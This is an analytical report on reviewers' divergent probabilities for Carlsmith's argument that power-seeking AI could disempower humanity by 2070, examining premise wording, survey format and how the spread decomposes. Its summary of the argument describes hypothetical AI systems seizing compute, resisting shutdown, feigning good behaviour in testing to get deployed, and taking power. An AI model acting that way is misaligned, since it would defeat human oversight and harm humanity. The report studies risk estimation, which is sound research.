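# How far different readings explain reviewers' divergent estimates of power-seeking AI risk

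## The report, the survey and the reviewers' numbers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined an argument that advanced AI systems will permanently take power from humanity before 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy sent the draft to outside reviewers and asked for their own probabilities on the same premises. The overall estimates in the twelve public reviews range from 0.00002% to above 77%.

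The reviewers may have expected very different futures, but some of the gap between their estimates may also come from the wording of the premises and the format of the survey. The premises depend on phrases such as "strong incentives", "superficially attractive" and "disempowering", and two people can agree about what AI will do while disagreeing about whether it fits the phrase. The survey also asked for a chain of conditional probabilities (how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true), and people do not always reach the same total this way as they would by naming one number.

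### What Carlsmith argued

Carlsmith takes "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Most AI accidents would fall far short of that. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to town A but none to town B during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the harm would be limited to the grid. He worries more about a system that would also hack into extra computing power to serve town A better, or resist people trying to take the grid away from it.

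He expects such behaviour because power helps with almost any objective, so an agent that plans well and understands its situation has some reason to acquire it. People also seek power when it is easy to get. Few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

This matters only if the objectives go wrong, and the report gives two ways that could happen. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, human judges gave positive feedback to a system that only looked as if it was grasping an object, a case that Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, discusses in his completed copy of the survey, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Second, training selects for behaviour without determining the motive behind it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most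 men who could donate sperm never do.

After that, somebody has to deploy the faulty system. The system might behave well in testing because it has worked out that good behaviour gets it deployed. Or its makers might know about the risk and deploy it anyway, because it is very profitable or a competitor is close behind. Society then has to fail to correct the problem, despite any smaller disasters that come first.

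### The definitions and the six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

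This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Carlsmith deliberately included weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. An APS system may also consist of many smaller systems working together. He meant "today's world" literally, and explained in a reply to Garfinkel that he tied the standard to present conditions to allow for a future in which APS systems exist but everyone else's defences have also improved.

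A footnote in the survey defines the other terms. Misaligned behaviour is "unintended behavior that arises in virtue of problems with a system's objectives". A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, since its objective was the one its designer intended. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour that involves trying to gain or maintain power in unintended ways. A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking "on any of the inputs it's in fact exposed to".

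Whether a system is practically PS-aligned depends only on how it behaves in the situations it actually encounters. A system that would seize control of a bank's computers if connected to them still counts, provided nobody ever connects it and it encounters nothing else that would lead it to seek power. A reviewer judging practical alignment therefore has to consider the monitoring and restrictions around a system as well as the system itself. Carlsmith's stricter notion, full PS-alignment, covers every input compatible with the physical conditions of our universe, but the survey did not ask about it.

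The premises below keep the survey's key phrases. Each is about what happens by 2070, and each one after Timelines is conditional on all those before it. The last column gives Carlsmith's own figures from 2021.

| Premise | What the survey asked reviewers to judge | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | "it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% |
| Incentives | "there will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% |
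| Alignment Difficulty | It will prove "much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed" than ones that turn out "practically PS-misaligned if deployed" (even if "relevant decision-makers don't know this") and that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | "some deployed APS systems" will meet "inputs where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", for instance by "collectively causing >$1 trillion 2021-dollars of damage" | 65% |
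| Disempowerment | "some of this misaligned power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" until it reaches "the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% |
| Catastrophe | "this disempowerment would constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% |

Another footnote broadens the meaning of "incentives". If people will buy tables, and flammable tables are the cheapest to make, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fire-resistant one. The wording also differs slightly between documents. The published report's introduction refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, whereas the survey asked only about building them.

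Carlsmith gave short reasons for his numbers. His 65% for Timelines came from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other work at Open Philanthropy. His 20% doubt about Incentives came mostly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness might be less useful than they look, with collections of specialised systems doing the work instead. He found Alignment Difficulty the hardest to think about because it compares two difficulties. Even if aligned systems are hard to build, misaligned ones that still look worth deploying might also be hard to get, given decent testing. For High-Impact Failures, he counted on some early warnings and on everyone involved strongly wanting to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He put Disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls very far short of the end of human control. He admitted he had not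 thought much about Catastrophe.

The product of the six figures is 5.1%. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit every premise, for example if someone built an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He was unsure of these figures, and gave a low-end estimate of about 0.1% and a high-end estimate of about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall figure to above 10%.

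### How the survey worked

The survey followed the report section by section. After a short summary of each stage, reviewers were asked whether they found the discussion persuasive and, at the relevant point, for a "rough probability" on the premise. Near the end, the survey listed Carlsmith's six figures, his total and his range, and reviewers were asked whether anything stood out as unreasonable. They were then asked for their own overall probability, so they had his numbers in front of them when they gave it. They could also have seen his numbers earlier, in the report itself.

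Open Philanthropy told reviewers in its instructions that they would be assigning probabilities to "imprecisely operationalized claims", meaning claims that do not spell out what would settle them, and that a "loose sense" of their view was enough. It reasoned that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible".

A footnote offers a way to make such numbers precise by comparing bets. Someone who thinks it less than 10% probable that Kanye West will be the next president would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on West, if either bet would win $10,000. This works for presidents because nobody disputes who holds the office. A bet on "strong incentives" would need a standard for what counts as strong, and two reviewers might have had different standards in mind.

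Carlsmith anticipated this, writing that people who disagree about a particular premise "may not have the same thing in mind", though one person working through the argument alone can keep to a single interpretation. He thought the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment was less ambiguous than the steps leading to it. He left the premises loose because a very precise version can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

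The overall question asks only about existential catastrophe "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". A reviewer who answers it literally should report the product of the six conditional probabilities, as Garfinkel did: "My answers imply a probability of .4%." A reviewer who has every kind of AI disaster in mind would report a higher number. According to the column heading in the public spreadsheet, the overall estimates do not necessarily come from the premises, so the product and the stated overall estimate need separate names.

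### Who answered, and when

Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) bears the date 10 August 2021, and he noted that it gave his views as of about July. Carlsmith published the collected reviews on 16 December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), with his replies to some of them. He added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023, so the table mixes answers that became public more than a year and a half apart. (In October 2023 he also added forecasts from 21 superforecasters, who took a very similar survey.)

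The reviewers had varied backgrounds. Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast AI progress, and Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. Aschenbrenner described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". Carlsmith identifies one anonymous reviewer as a software engineer on an AI research team and the other as an academic computer scientist. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have widened the range of estimates.

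The reviewers are a small group of invited readers, not a sample of expert opinion. The table lists their answers as they appear in the spreadsheet that Carlsmith linked to the reviews, ordered by stated overall estimate.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | blank | 95%, given Timelines only | 95% for one premise covering the last three | blank | blank | >77% |
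| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% (about 35–40% for any AI-mediated existential catastrophe) |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, for reference* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
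| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | N/A | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (possibly >0.99%) | 50% | N/A | >80% | <<1% | <<0.1% (queried) | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's row looks odd because he answered different questions. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses the three-premise version of the argument from the appendix to Carlsmith's report. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible, 95% to aligning them being difficult, and 95% to deployed, misaligned systems disempowering humans on an existentially catastrophic scale. The product is 77%. He thought this was a bit low, partly because some of the catastrophes he expected would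 not satisfy all three premises, which is why the spreadsheet has "above".

The spreadsheet notes some ambiguity about whether Anonymous 2's Timelines answer was above 99% or above 0.99%. It also marks this reviewer's Catastrophe figure as possibly based on a misinterpretation of the premise. Neither question is resolved in the spreadsheet. The remaining gaps are two missing figures, Anonymous 2's for Alignment Difficulty and Wallace's for Catastrophe.

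Most of the reviewers were closer together than the headline range suggests, with seven of the twelve giving overall estimates between 0.4% and 12%. But reviewers with similar totals could still hold quite different views. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both ended at 2%, but Wallace thought APS systems unlikely by 2070 and trillion-dollar failures nearly certain if the earlier premises held, while Anonymous 1 thought almost the reverse. Thorstad, who had the lowest total, gave both Timelines and Catastrophe higher probabilities than Carlsmith did.

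### Three ways to get different numbers

From here on, a reading is what a reviewer thinks it would take for a premise to be true. Interpretive disagreement is a difference in probabilities that would vanish if both people answered the same fully spelled-out question. Suppose two friends discuss whether a new café will be busy on Saturday. One says 80%, meaning that most of the tables will be occupied. The other says 20%, meaning that there will be a queue out of the door. When both estimate the chance that at least ten people will be queuing at noon, they both say 20%, so their original disagreement was only about what "busy" meant.

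Substantive disagreement is the difference that remains when people are answering the same question. The friends agree to estimate the chance of ten people queuing at noon, but one expects a street festival next door to bring in a crowd and says 70%, while the other thinks the festival will draw customers away and stays at 20%. To settle this, they need to find out more about the festival or wait until Saturday, since more careful wording would not help.

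A format effect can lead one person to give two different estimates of the same thing. Suppose a traveller says she has a 90% chance of catching an early flight. If she is instead asked how likely she is to wake up on time, then how likely the taxi is to come if she does, then the same for the traffic and the security queue, she says 95% each time, and the product is 81%. Her plans and what she means by "catch the flight" are the same in both cases.

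Carlsmith acknowledged that the six-premise survey could also make estimates too low. People may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises having come true when they judge the later ones, and if they are reluctant to give very high probabilities, every extra premise lowers the product. His shorter version was partly meant to counter this, and he also wrote versions that ask whether things will turn out fine. He was not persuaded that fewer steps are always better, because people answering a single question can overlook how many things have to happen for the answer to be yes.

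A single estimate in the table can reflect all three. Thorstad's 0.1% on Alignment Difficulty might reflect a demanding reading of "much harder", a firm expectation that developers will manage to align their systems, or both, and he might have answered differently if the question had been asked in another form. We can't tell these apart from the figure alone, so any case for one of them has to rest on the comments reviewers wrote with their numbers and on Carlsmith's replies.

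## How a different reading changes a probability

To answer the question about Alignment Difficulty, a reviewer has to estimate how much harder aligned systems will be to build and decide how much harder counts as "much harder". Call the extra difficulty X and the cut-off t. Nobody knows X, so the reviewer considers a range of possible values, some more likely than others. The reviewer's answer is the probability that X is greater than t, or P(X > t).

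Suppose Ruth and Omar are each estimating the probability that a practically PS-aligned system would be much harder to build than a misaligned one that still looks worth deploying. They have the same expectations about the extra cost of building the aligned system. Out of 100 equally likely futures, it is at most 25% in 30, between 25% and 100% in another 30, and above 100% in the remaining 40. Ruth counts anything above 25% as much harder, so she answers 70%. Omar wouldn't call a system much harder to build unless it cost more than twice as much, so he answers 40%.

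Ingrid uses the same cut-off as Ruth but is more hopeful about alignment. The extra cost is at most 25% in 60 of her 100 futures, between 25% and 100% in another 25, and above 100% in the remaining 15, so she also answers 40%. Tom shares Ingrid's expectations and Omar's cut-off, so he answers 15%.

| | "Much harder" means over 25% extra | "Much harder" means over 100% extra |
|---|---|---|
| Expects alignment to be costly | Ruth: 70% | Omar: 40% |
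| Expects alignment to be cheaper | Ingrid: 40% | Tom: 15% |

Ruth answers 70%, while Omar and Ingrid both answer 40%. Omar disagrees with Ruth only about what a phrase means, and Ingrid disagrees with her only about AI. Omar and Ingrid seem to agree, but if someone asked them both about a cost increase of more than 100%, he would say 40% and she would say 15%.

The cut-off matters only if people think X could well fall between the two candidates. Ruth and Omar both put 30% on that range, which is why their answers are 30 points apart. If they both expected alignment to add either almost no difficulty or an enormous amount, they would give nearly the same answer whatever they meant by "much harder". By the same arithmetic, two reviewers with identical beliefs could give 80% and 0.1% for the same premise just because they read it differently, but only if both put 79.9% on the range between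 their cut-offs.

### How linguists treat words like "tall"

Linguists call words such as "tall" and "long" gradable adjectives, and in most of their theories the threshold for applying these words depends on context. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* that a two-metre pole may be long beside shorter poles but not beside longer ones. They also imagine a garden shop that sells poles from one to three metres in one-centimetre steps, each labelled with its length. A customer who wants to support a small tree would call some of them long and others not long, and would hesitate over the ones in between. The customer already knows the length of every pole, so more measuring would not help.

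Many other words depend on context without causing this trouble. When a ranger at Indiana Dunes State Park asks "Are you a resident?" to work out the entrance fee, visitors know the ranger means a resident of Indiana.

Comparatives are usually sharper too. Kennedy notes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that "Kim is taller than Lee" is true even if the difference is five millimetres, however tall the two are. If the survey had asked only whether aligned systems would be "harder" to build, any extra difficulty would have counted. Adding "much" makes a cut-off necessary again. An explicit measure such as "two metres long" removes that need. The trillion dollars in High-Impact Failures could have done the same, but the survey offered it only as an example.

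The threshold model also assumes that everyone has the same X in mind. That is reasonable for height, but Kennedy discusses words such as "healthy" that combine several measurements, including blood pressure, temperature and weight. "Harder" may be more like "healthy", since one reviewer might think of money and another of years of research. They could then give different answers even if they agreed about both.

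People still manage to communicate with these words. One explanation, which Xiang and colleagues take from the linguists Lassiter and Goodman, is that listeners work out the threshold and the fact together. In symbols, for a length ℓ, a threshold θ and an utterance u:

P(ℓ, θ | u) ∝ P(speaker says u | ℓ, θ) × P(ℓ) × P(θ)

Suppose a shopper hears "that pole is long". If the threshold were so low that 75% of poles passed it, the remark would say very little. If only 1% passed, it would be a surprisingly strong claim. The shopper therefore settles on something in between and concludes that the pole is well above average. (In their experiments, this model predicted what people took a sentence to communicate better than whether they judged it true.)

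This works because the shopper knows roughly how long garden poles are. Reviewers had no similar experience with past APS systems. One might have compared alignment with making ordinary software reliable and another with making nuclear power safe, so they could have understood "much harder" quite differently.

The linguist Chris Barker (2002) shows that the same sentence can inform a listener about either a fact or the standard for applying a word. Someone who hears "Feynman is tall" normally learns about Feynman's height. But if a visitor at a party can already see Feynman and has just asked what counts as tall in this country, the visitor learns about the standard instead. A reader who sees only "40%" in the table of reviewers can't tell what the reviewer expects to happen or how the reviewer read the claim.

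### When the answers are multiplied

Reading one premise strictly lowers its probability but can raise the probability of the next premise, and sometimes the two changes cancel exactly.

In a simplified example that omits the other premises, AI systems disempower humanity in 20 of 100 equally likely futures. Ruth reads "high-impact" loosely and finds high-impact failures in 80 futures, including all 20 that end in disempowerment. Her next answer, the probability of disempowerment given such failures, is therefore 20 out of 80, or 25%. Omar reads the term strictly and finds such failures in only 40 futures, including the same 20, so his next answer is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

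- Ruth: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2
- Omar: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Ruth and Omar differ by 40 points on one premise and 25 on the next, but both totals are 20%. The 80 cancels in Ruth's calculation, (80/100) × (20/80), and the 40 cancels in Omar's, (40/100) × (20/40). More generally, if A is the premise and D is disempowerment, P(A) × P(D | A) is the probability that both happen. When D cannot happen without A, this equals P(D).

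A premise is entailed if, on every reading under discussion, it must be true whenever the final catastrophe happens. AI systems could hardly take power from all of humanity without doing something high-impact, so a stricter or looser reading of "high-impact" should not change the overall probability of catastrophe.

"Much harder" is different. Suppose again that 20 of the futures in which Ruth and Omar estimated the cost of alignment end in disempowerment. The extra cost is above 100% in 15 of these and between 25% and 100% in the other five, where it was still enough to tempt somebody to deploy a misaligned system. Ruth's loose reading covers 70 futures, including all 20 that end in disempowerment, while Omar's strict reading covers 40, including only 15 of the 20.

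- Ruth: 0.7 × (20/70) = 0.20
- Omar: 0.4 × (15/40) = 0.15

Omar and Ruth both put the probability of disaster at 20%, but five of the disasters Omar expects don't satisfy the premise as he reads it, so his product leaves them out. A looser reading can bring such cases back, but it can't raise the product above 20%.

Carlsmith described estimates based on the premises as lower bounds because some catastrophes fall outside them. Besides the APS system built out of curiosity, he noted that somebody might deploy a misaligned system by accident even if it did not look attractive, and that systems falling short of the APS definition might also seek power. A catastrophe therefore does not entail Incentives or Alignment Difficulty, and reading either premise strictly can lower the total.

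If readers interpret the last premise differently, no later estimate can offset the difference. Carlsmith invited readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe. If one reader counts all 20 disempowerments as existential catastrophes and another counts only 12, their totals will be 20% and 12%.

### Keeping to one reading

Cancelling also requires the reviewer to keep the same reading for both questions. Suppose Omar says 40% for High-Impact Failures because he counts only enormous failures. When he reaches Disempowerment, after another summary and another set of questions, he is thinking of the milder failures that Ruth would count. He answers 25%, as she did, and his product falls to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, half of what he believes. If he instead moved from a loose reading to a strict one, he would get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, twice what he believes.

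Anyone who combines answers from different people can make the same mistake. Multiplying Ruth's 80% by Omar's 50% gives 40%, although both of them think the risk is 20%. Averaging their answers premise by premise gives 0.6 × 0.375, or 22.5%. Carlsmith encouraged readers who disagreed with his Timelines figure to substitute their own. This is fine as long as they mean the same thing by "APS system" as he does, since his other five numbers depend on that meaning.

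Carlsmith's own estimates show how much the probability of one premise can depend on the premises before it. In the six-premise argument, he gave Alignment Difficulty 40%, assuming strong incentives. In the three-premise version, which leaves out Incentives, he gave it 35%, because he reasoned that without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would be attractive enough to deploy. Since he thought strong incentives 80% likely, these figures imply he would have given Alignment Difficulty only about 15% if incentives were weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). By this reasoning, a reviewer who sets a higher bar for "strong" should give Alignment Difficulty a higher probability, because they are considering futures with even stronger incentives.

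### A phrase that runs through the argument

The first four premises use the term "APS system", and Disempowerment refers back to the power-seeking of those systems. The term's definition also contains phrases that are matters of degree, including "significant power" and "reasonable accuracy", and people can disagree about how much planning is enough to qualify.

One person could answer the survey twice with the same expectations about the future, first using a loose definition of an APS system and then a strict one. Under the strict definition, fewer futures contain APS systems by 2070. But the systems that qualify are more capable, so this person expects them to be more tempting to build, harder to align and more dangerous when they fail. The table shows how many of 100 futures remain after each premise and the survey answers those counts imply.

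| Premise | Loose: futures left | Loose: answer | Strict: futures left | Strict: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80 | 80% | 50 | 50% |
| Incentives | 60 | 75% | 40 | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 30 | 50% | 24 | 60% |
| High-Impact Failures | 24 | 80% | 20 | 83% |
| Disempowerment | 20 | 83% | 18 | 90% |

All five answers change, but the total falls only from 20% to 18%. The two-point drop is the probability that systems that don't meet the strict definition disempower humanity. Someone who saw only the two sets of answers might count five disagreements about AI, although all five differences come from one definition.

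The later probabilities won't necessarily all go up. Someone who thinks companies will want capable tools but not systems that plan for themselves might give Incentives a lower probability under the strict definition, and the total could then change much more. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the premises as independent and explain each gap separately.

### Banning the disputed word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about what an expression means and their apparent disagreement about the world arises wholly from that. His opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "goes round" means. He does if it means being to the squirrel's north, then its east, south and west, but not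 if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Separating the two meanings settles the argument, and philosophers can use the same method to check whether other disagreements are about words.

The test, which Chalmers calls the method of elimination, works like this:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a claim, in the remaining vocabulary, that the two people still disagree about and that forms part of their original dispute. Roughly, settling this claim should settle the original one.
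3. If they find such a claim, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

A dispute about whether Pluto is a planet may end once both people stop using the word "planet", but two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

Ruth and Omar can stop using the phrase "much harder" and instead give separate probabilities that the extra cost is above 25% and above 100%. Both say 70% and 40%, so their dispute was verbal. Ruth and Ingrid do the same and still disagree, because Ingrid says 40% and 15%. A dispute over "much harder" can therefore be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another. Chalmers makes the same point about disputes over free will.

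Many disputes are partly about wording, and these are harder to measure. Suppose Ruth says 70% and Tom says 15%, a gap of 55 points. If both use Ruth's cut-off, they say 70% and 40%, so 30 points of disagreement remain and the wording accounted for 25. If both use Tom's cut-off, they say 40% and 15%, so 25 points remain and the wording accounted for 30. Neither cut-off is more correct, so there may be no single answer to how much of two reviewers' gap comes from interpretation, even if we know exactly what both meant and believed.

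The replacement words can be ambiguous too. Ruth and Tom might agree to talk about "cost" and then find that only one of them includes the profits a company loses by launching late. They would then have to ban "cost" and try again. If people give a different number after a survey question is reworded, that doesn't prove the old wording was ambiguous, because the new wording may have prompted them to think of something they had overlooked, or changed the format in which they answer.

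Chalmers offers the test as a rule of thumb and discusses exceptions. Two philosophers may agree on every other fact about an action and still disagree about whether it is right. If they ban "right", they will want to say "ought", and if they ban that too, they may have no way left to state their disagreement, though he thinks it is still real. He says the same about disagreements over whether mice are conscious. Both kinds of question can come up under Catastrophe, since Carlsmith mentions that someone might think a future under the AI systems' control would not be so bad because the systems might be conscious and feel pleasure. Two reviewers could define "existential catastrophe" in the same way and still disagree about whether such a future has any value.

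## Which premises and which answer formats account for the spread

Different readings of "strong incentives" could explain only a small part of the spread, even if they caused every disagreement about Incentives. Answers to that premise ranged from 20% to 90%, so replacing the lowest with the highest makes a product 4.5 times larger, while Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's.

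The table below makes the same comparison for every premise. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers published these ratios. They were calculated for this report from the answers in the spreadsheet, as were the other calculations that follow, unless attributed to someone.

| Premise | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Highest ÷ lowest | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% (Wallace) | 90% (Anonymous 1) | 9 | 9 |
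| Incentives | 20% (Thorstad) | 90% (Kokotajlo, Lifland) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.1% (Thorstad) | 80% (Anonymous 1) | 800 | 5.3 |
| High-Impact Failures | 10% (Anonymous 1) | 95% (Wallace) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% (Thorstad) | 95% (Kokotajlo) | 190 | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 50% (Aschenbrenner) | 98% (Kokotajlo, Nanda, Thorstad) | 2 | 2 |

These figures leave out Soares, who answered different questions, and Anonymous 2, who mostly gave bounds instead of numbers. Anonymous 2 put Disempowerment far below 1%, so including that answer gives a ratio above 95 for Disempowerment even without Thorstad.

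Each premise's ratio limits how much of the spread a phrase in that premise can explain through the answers to it. "Much harder" and "superficially attractive" are both in Alignment Difficulty, so together they can explain at most a factor of 5.3 when Thorstad is excluded. It is harder to set such a limit for a term like "APS system", because it affects the answers to several premises. The ratios also don't measure how differently people read a premise. Five people, including Carlsmith, gave Incentives exactly 80%, and if they had different standards for "strong", agreeing on one standard would move their answers apart.

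There is also a limit to how much a different reading can raise a product, because no answer can exceed 100%. If Thorstad had read "strong incentives" so loosely that he considered the premise certain, and changed nothing else, his product would have risen from 0.00002% to 0.0001%. Raising Garfinkel's answer for Alignment Difficulty from 15% to 100% would increase his product from 0.4% to 2.7%, still less than a tenth of Lifland's.

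### Splitting the spread between the premises

The largest and smallest answers to each premise don't show which premises separate the reviewers as a group, because no reviewer gave the lowest answer to all of them. Excluding Thorstad, the ratios of largest to smallest answer for the six premises multiply to more than 7,000. But when the six answers of each of the other eight reviewers who answered every premise are multiplied together, the results differ by a factor of 108 at most.

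That factor of 108 is the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. Dividing Kokotajlo's answers by Garfinkel's, in the order of the premises, gives

2.57 × 1.13 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.17 × 1.31 ≈ 108.

The two reviewers' estimates differ by a factor of 108, of which Alignment Difficulty contributes a factor of 5. Because the factors multiply, we can measure each one's share of the gap with logarithms, which add when numbers are multiplied. The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 has to be raised to produce it, so multiplying 10 by 100 to get 1,000 corresponds to adding 1 and 2 to get 3. The logarithm of 108 is about 2.03 and that of 5 is about 0.70, so Alignment Difficulty accounts for 34% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

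The same idea extends to a group. Write p₁ to p₆ for a reviewer's six answers and T for the product:

log T = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₆

The variance of log T measures how widely the reviewers' totals are scattered, as the average squared distance from the mean. The covariance of log p₁ with log T measures how far the answers to Timelines rise and fall with the totals. Since log T is the sum of its six parts, its variance is the sum of their six covariances with it, and each premise gets a share:

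share of premise i = Cov(log pᵢ, log T) ÷ Var(log T)

A premise gets a large share of the spread if reviewers gave widely different answers to it and those with low answers also had low totals. The shares add up to 100%, but a share can be negative if reviewers with higher answers to that premise tend to have lower totals.

The first column of results uses Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland, Nanda, Tarsney and Anonymous 1. The next column shows how far each share moves when any one of these reviewers is left out, and the last adds Thorstad to the original eight.

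| Premise | Eight reviewers | Leaving out any one of the eight | Eight plus Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 15% to 23% | 1% |
| Incentives | 2% | −2% to 5% | 9% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 25% | 12% to 29% | 48% |
| High-Impact Failures | 17% | 11% to 27% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 18% to 28% | 36% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 7% to 15% | 0% |

The incentives premise accounts for little of the spread among the eight reviewers. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who had the lowest totals, both gave it 80%, while Nanda gave it 50% and still reached 9% overall. Different readings of "strong incentives" therefore can't explain much of the spread, unless they also changed the reviewers' later answers.

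With so few reviewers, a single one can change the figures considerably. Alignment Difficulty falls from 25% to 12% if Garfinkel is left out, because his 15% was by far the lowest of the eight answers. High-Impact Failures falls from 17% to 11% without Anonymous 1, who gave it 10%. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Disempowerment divided the reviewers more than Timelines did.

Including Thorstad has a much bigger effect. He alone accounts for 77% of the squared distance from the mean, so the last column mostly shows how he differs from the other eight. Timelines' share of the spread drops from 20% to 1%, even though the other eight answers are unchanged, because Thorstad gave it 75%, which is above average and so doesn't help explain why his total is so low.

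Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 10% and Disempowerment 90%, while Garfinkel gave them 50% and 30%. Their probabilities that both premises are true, given the earlier ones, are much closer, at 9% for Anonymous 1 and 15% for Garfinkel. A stricter reading of "high-impact" can lower the answer for High-Impact Failures and raise the one for Disempowerment without changing this combined probability. The two premises' combined share of 42% is therefore easier to interpret than their separate shares of 17% and 25%.

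None of these shares measures how differently reviewers interpreted the premises. Alignment Difficulty's share would be 25% whether reviewers had different expectations about AI or different standards for "much harder".

### From Carlsmith's 5% to Thorstad's 0.00002%

Carlsmith's product is about 233,000 times Thorstad's. The table starts from Carlsmith's total and replaces his answers with Thorstad's one at a time.

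| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Effect on the total | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 5.1% |
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | × 1.15 | 5.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | ÷ 4 | 1.5% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | ÷ 400 | 0.0037% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | ÷ 2.2 | 0.0017% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | ÷ 80 | 0.000021% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | × 1.03 | 0.000022% |

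Thorstad's answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment together make his total 32,000 times lower than it would be with Carlsmith's answers, which accounts for 84% of the gap between their totals on a logarithmic scale. Incentives accounts for another 11%. If Thorstad had given Carlsmith's answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been 0.7%, slightly above Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's.

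The ratios are the same whichever answer is replaced first, but the changes in percentage points depend on the order. Replacing Alignment Difficulty first would take the total from 5.1% to about 0.01%, and the eightyfold disagreement about Disempowerment would then look negligible in percentage points.

Thorstad (2026) explains further why he doubts the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The instrumental convergence thesis is roughly the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and he argues that none of its leading defences establishes it in a form strong enough to support the case for power-seeking risk. This disagreement is about AI, and would remain even if everyone agreed on their terms. But the paper was written five years later, so it can't show how he read "much harder" in 2021, or how much of the factor of 400 came from that reading.

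Some people took the size of the number as a sign that something had gone wrong. One commenter under Carlsmith's collection of reviews "guffawed" at it and recommended a calibration exercise, which trains people to match their confidence to how often they are right. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with extreme probabilities, since anyone considering millions of distinct possibilities has to give most of them tiny ones. (The second commenter still thought some of the numbers "pretty ridiculous".)

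Anonymous 2's estimate of below 0.001% can't be broken down this way because there is no answer for Alignment Difficulty. Anonymous 2 put Catastrophe far below 0.1%, and the spreadsheet marks that answer as a possible misinterpretation. Everyone else who gave a separate figure for that premise put it between 50% and 98%. If Anonymous 2 misread the question and would otherwise have said at least 50%, correcting the answer would multiply the product by more than 500, a larger factor than any in the table above.

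### Products and stated estimates
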